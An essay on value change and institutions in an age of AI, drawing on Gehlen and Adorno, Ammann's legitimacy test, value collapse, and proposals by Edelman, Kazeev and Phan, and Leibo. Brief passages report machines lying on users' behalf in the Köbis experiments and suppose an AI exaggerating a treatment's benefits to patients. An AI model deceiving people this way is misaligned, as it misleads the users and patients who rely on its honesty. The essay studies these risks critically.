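Gehlen and Adorno disagreed most about institutions. Gehlen thought that institutions protect people from themselves and restrain people's tendency to decay. Adorno accepted that people look for relief, but he thought that institutions cause much of the distress they want relief from. He compared such people to a child who runs back to hide behind the skirts of the mother who drove it out into the cold. He argued that institutions seem like fate only because people have forgotten that institutions consist of relations between human beings, who can change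 them.

Gehlen wanted to conserve the institutions that remained. He and Adorno had lived through four forms of government, three revolutions and two world wars, and he thought the destruction of so many institutions had left people insecure. In his view, anyone who hoped to reform a university, for instance, should first serve in one for a few decades to learn what was wrong with it.

Adorno replied that people mostly followed the paths laid out for them and resisted far too little. He said their fear had real causes, including their knowledge that they were potentially unemployed and that "it all runs without us". Gehlen called this a horrible thought, and it is close to what Kulveit and colleagues now fear from AI.

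Towards the end of their debate, Gehlen asked Adorno whether everyone should have to carry the burden of reflecting on fundamental problems. Adorno said yes, arguing that as long as others relieve people of responsibility, their happiness is an illusion that will one day burst with dreadful consequences. Gehlen found this magnificent but utopian, and warned against making people dissatisfied with the little they had left. The unemployed of Marienthal offer some support for Gehlen, since they lost interest in books and politics once they no longer had factory work to structure their days. But they were also poor and hungry, which may explain some of that loss of interest.

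In his 2025 farewell lecture in Frankfurt, the philosopher Christoph Menke returned to the quarrel, using a television debate from 1967. *Institutions are more than shells* (Geyer, 2025) reports that Menke contrasted Gehlen, for whom institutions make freedom possible by limiting it, with Adorno, for whom they repress it. Menke found both views too simple. He defended institutions in the name of "history, politics, change, revolution" rather than stability.

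Geyer objects that Adorno and Gehlen were never simply opposed, because both thought freedom depends on institutions. Their 1965 debate partly supports him, since Adorno wanted to replace oppressive institutions with better ones rather than do without any. But the two gave opposite answers on whether to spare people hard decisions. Menke's defence is useful whichever of them was right, because people who want to reconsider their values together need somewhere to argue, decide and later change their minds.

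### What makes a change of values legitimate

If nobody can say what human beings are meant to value, it may be easier to judge the process by which their values change. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) opens the essay series *The Value Change Problem* with the claim that values are malleable. The series later argues that a change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it.

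In one example, a man finds jazz boring but suspects he is missing something. He spends weeks listening attentively and comes to love it. A woman also comes to love jazz, but only because she has joined a cult that venerates it and uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. They end up with the same value, so the difference must lie in how they got there. In a third case, a website's recommendations turn someone who had no opinion about jazz into an obsessive within weeks. Ammann considers this case mixed because nobody forced the listener, but the recommendations served the company's interests and may have made it harder to stop.

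This test can rule out changes that most people would welcome. A button that instantly made everyone peaceful would fail it, because nobody could turn back halfway. Having a child also changes what people care about and is irreversible, although most parents choose it freely.

Children are a bigger problem for the test. If the daughter keeps her sense of duty and her grandchildren never acquire it, the family's values have changed, but no single person has gone through a change they could have directed or stopped. Ammann says parenting and education need further work. One could perhaps extend the test across generations by asking whether the adults could have noticed the change and acted on it, and whether the children know of other ways to live and can take them up.

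It can also be harmful if values stop developing. The essays borrow the idea of value collapse from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. People tend to notice what they value, but if they adopt an explicit measure of it, they notice what the measure covers and overlook the rest. A student who aims for a high grade average may stop noticing whether the subject interests her, and then she can't find out that her aim left something out.

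AI could make this worse by pursuing a measure more thoroughly than people do. A manager reading job applications sometimes realises from an odd one that the firm needs something it didn't advertise for. A program that scores applications by the firm's existing criteria would reject that candidate, and the firm wouldn't discover the need. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies based on its user's known tastes is unlikely to suggest one the user would have to learn to like.

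Explicit measures can be useful. Grades, for example, let a university compare students from different schools. But a measure becomes a problem when people lose the chance to notice that it needs revising.

### Arranged marriage and delegated dishonesty

In Japanese national surveys, about seven in ten couples who married in the 1930s had an arranged marriage, compared with about one in twenty who married in the early 2010s. This change passes the test fairly well. Young people could compare their parents' marriages with those of friends who had chosen for themselves, and anyone who preferred an introduction could still ask relatives or an agency. City jobs and wages also contributed, which nobody planned, but they mostly gave young people more options.

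The older custom often did worse on the same test. A daughter who could not refuse a match had little chance to form her own view of marriage. If an institution shaped people's values by leaving them no alternative, the loss of those values is not obviously a harm. A legitimate change can still bring losses. Parents lost authority, shy people lost help in finding a partner, and many more Japanese now never marry.

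A decline in honesty caused by AI would be different. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, many people who would not have lied themselves turned a dial towards profit and let a machine lie for them. It is conjecture that years of this would make people care less about honesty, but if it did, the change would fail the test, because nobody would have decided to value honesty less. Users would have set the dial without having to decide whether to lie, so they would not have noticed the change and could not reverse it.

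The case also exposes a gap in the test, because self-determination concerns only the person whose values change. A salesman who trained himself to feel no guilt about lying would have directed the whole process, but his customers would still suffer. A full judgement also has to consider the people who live with the result. When arranged marriage declined, these were largely the couples who made the choice. If a family stops visiting, most of the loss falls on the father, who may have had no say.

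### Aligning institutions as well as AI

Edelman and colleagues want to redesign institutions and AI systems together, because an AI system that does exactly what a company wants can still fail its users. They describe how a value gets lost as it passes through several organisations, which is value collapse on a larger scale. For example, a person wants meaningful connection, a platform records this as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue.

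Their remedy is "thick" models of value, which record why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values. The most developed example is a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A chatbot interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing an answer. Some people first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one because of the Bible. On reflection, they cared about whether she could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience.

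Participants then judge whether a person who moved from one of these values to another would become wiser. A computer combines the judgements to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value was not among those rated wisest.

A change in values can be an improvement rather than drift if the new value corrects an error or omission in the old one, or resolves a conflict between two values. Respect for a listener, for example, can resolve a conflict between honesty and tact by explaining when each is appropriate. Indifference to a lonely father would presumably not be an improvement, because it leaves out something that the old duty to him covered.

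For the economy, Edelman and colleagues suggest AI intermediaries that bargain on behalf of thousands of customers and pay suppliers by how much they improve customers' lives, as the customers understand improvement. A care company would then earn more for helping the father live well rather than for providing more hours of service. But somebody would have to measure how well he was living, and a company paid according to a measure will aim to score well on it, so the proposal could reproduce the value collapse it was meant to cure. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the open questions and acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

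The strongest objection to the method comes from Hodgson's view that institutions shape the reasons people give. Participants who had never seen anyone care for a dying parent could hardly report that doing so makes a person wiser. The method therefore works best while people still remember several ways of living, and would become less reliable as the institutions disappeared.

### A floor that does not depend on preferences

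Kazeev and Phan avoid this difficulty on a few essential points by not asking people what they prefer. They propose that an AI system should aim for competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. It may not sacrifice any of these constraints for a better result, and it should refuse if it cannot meet them all. Within these constraints, it can adapt to local customs and reasonable disagreements, such as how to weigh economic growth against conservation.

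They have a good reason not to follow majorities everywhere. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults consider physical punishment necessary. In some countries most adults hold that view, and an AI system that reflected it would recommend hitting children.

To check whether a system meets this standard, researchers can compare its forecasts with events, its advice with the results, and its stated confidence with its internal probabilities. The honesty constraint also rules out kind lies. A system optimized only for results might learn to exaggerate a treatment's benefits so that patients would take it. A system under the constraint could not tell the father that his daughter had called when she had not. It also would not misreport a die roll, however far the user turned the dial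 towards profit.

Critics may say that the floor is a product of the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan grant that any defence of it comes from within some tradition. They reply that its parts have external benchmarks, and that people need accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules to achieve almost any goal. This is convincing for accuracy but less so for honesty, because a swindler does better with a dishonest assistant.

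Two other weaknesses matter more if institutions are failing. First, users supply the goals, so an honest, competent and lawful assistant could help the daughter stop visiting as readily as it could help her visit more often. Second, the floor would keep the AI system honest without preserving the daughter's loyalty.

The floor may also be less fixed than it sounds. Kazeev and Phan concede that people would discard an assistant that scolded them for wanting a sales pitch, so in practice they accept a standard of integrity that is higher than the surrounding society's but not absolute, and hope to raise it over time. If people became less honest, companies would feel pressure to lower the standard, and it could fall a long way and still be higher than society's.

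### AI that follows the norms of each community

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome...*, argue that much thinking about AI alignment assumes that people who reasoned well enough would agree on a single ethics. They treat this as optional, like the axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different geometry. They assume instead that moral disagreement will last, and ask "How can we live together?" rather than how to align AI with human values.

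In their picture, society is a quilt of communities with different norms, stitched together by conventions, courts and habits of compromise. These can hold the communities together without shared values. A person may obey a ruling she dislikes because she accepts the court's authority, fears punishment, benefits from the system or is used to obeying.

Leibo and colleagues argue that an AI system should behave as its particular setting requires. They want communities to be able to customise it, developers to keep adapting it, and several overlapping authorities to govern it. For example, a care system might encourage visits only in villages that expect them. They deny that this makes every practice acceptable. In their view, societies can still condemn war crimes and defend procedures that protect minorities, while treating these norms as practical achievements rather than timeless truths.

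The bribery that Kazeev and Phan describe is a difficult case for this proposal. Where everyone pays officials a little extra, an assistant that followed the community's norms would help its user do the same. An outside authority could forbid this help, but then the assistant would no longer be following those norms. The two proposals disagree largely about how many such limits AI needs and who should set them.

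The proposal also depends on communities that keep upholding norms. It builds on *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which holds that norms can be arbitrary, need not be fair or efficient, and can change quickly, as norms about smoking in public did. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) adds that sanctions, such as open disapproval, generate norms. On this account, the norm of visiting lasts only while relatives and neighbours react to missed visits. If machine care led them to stop reacting, the norm would disappear, and an AI system that followed local norms would adapt to each stage of the decline.

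The patchwork has one advantage here, which is that communities that kept a custom could have AI systems that respected it, so people elsewhere could see what they had given up. Without such examples, children would find it hard to take up any way of life other than the one they grew up with.

### Keeping some institutions in human hands

A society could also decide that people should still run certain institutions even if AI could do the work better. It might keep human jurors and teachers, require councillors to draft their own budgets, or give workers paid leave to visit relatives.

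Governments already protect some institutions from commercial pressure. Germany's constitution protects Sunday as a day of rest, and in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a Berlin law that let shops open on all four Sundays of Advent. People get more from a day off if their friends and relatives have the same one, but a shop that closes loses customers if its rivals open, so individual shops cannot easily preserve a shared day off.

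Removing such protection can have wide effects. Gruber and Hungerman found in 2008 that after American states repealed laws restricting Sunday trading, church attendance and donations fell, and drinking and drug use rose among people who had been religious. The laws had apparently helped to sustain churches and some of the conduct that went with them, even though they had not forced anyone to attend.

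Taking part can also build habits. John Gastil and colleagues found that Americans who had seldom voted were somewhat more likely to vote after deliberating on a criminal jury. This change in conduct may not last or reflect a change in values, but a society would lose such effects if machines replaced jurors.

Protecting institutions is risky because it can preserve bad ones as easily as good ones. If Japan had protected arranged marriage by law in the 1930s, it would have kept many young people from choosing their own spouses, which is the domination Adorno had in mind. A protected institution can also become a pretence. Jurors who know that a machine would reach a more accurate verdict may stop taking the task seriously. An innocent defendant convicted by such a jury could fairly object to being imprisoned so that other citizens could practise judging.

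These objections have less force against protecting the institutions people need to notice a change and reverse it, such as elections, a free press and schools that teach children about other ways of life. Protecting these does not decide in advance which values should win, and it fits Menke's reason for defending institutions. Courts are a harder case because accuracy matters so much there, but a human judge could at least hear appeals against a machine's decisions.

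For marriage, religion and family duty, it seems better to give people time and opportunity, through a free Sunday or paid leave for example, than to hold them to a particular form of each. Lawmakers could also give each protection an expiry date, so that people would have to decide again whether they wanted it.

### If values collapsed

If the strong version of the argument is true, interviews like those Edelman and colleagues recommend would record only passing moods once institutions were gone. Leibo and colleagues' proposal would also fail, because few communities would have norms for an AI system to follow.

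Kazeev and Phan's floor would still do some good. An AI system could go on giving accurate information and refusing to lie if its developers, who would live in the same society, still cared enough to maintain the standard. But its users might want something different every week, and lawfulness would mean little without working courts. The system could limit the damage, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to prefer one goal to another.

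Of the four proposals, only protecting institutions would directly address the cause of the collapse. It would have to begin early, because people who had already lost the values would see little reason to restore the institutions. Gehlen's advice to conserve what is left would then be sound, though people would still have to judge which institutions deserved protection.

If only the weak version is true, people will still have values to report and norms to uphold, and a society can combine all four proposals. A town could choose a care system that never lies to the father and respects his family's customs, pay the company according to how well he lives, and keep Sunday afternoons free so his daughter can visit.
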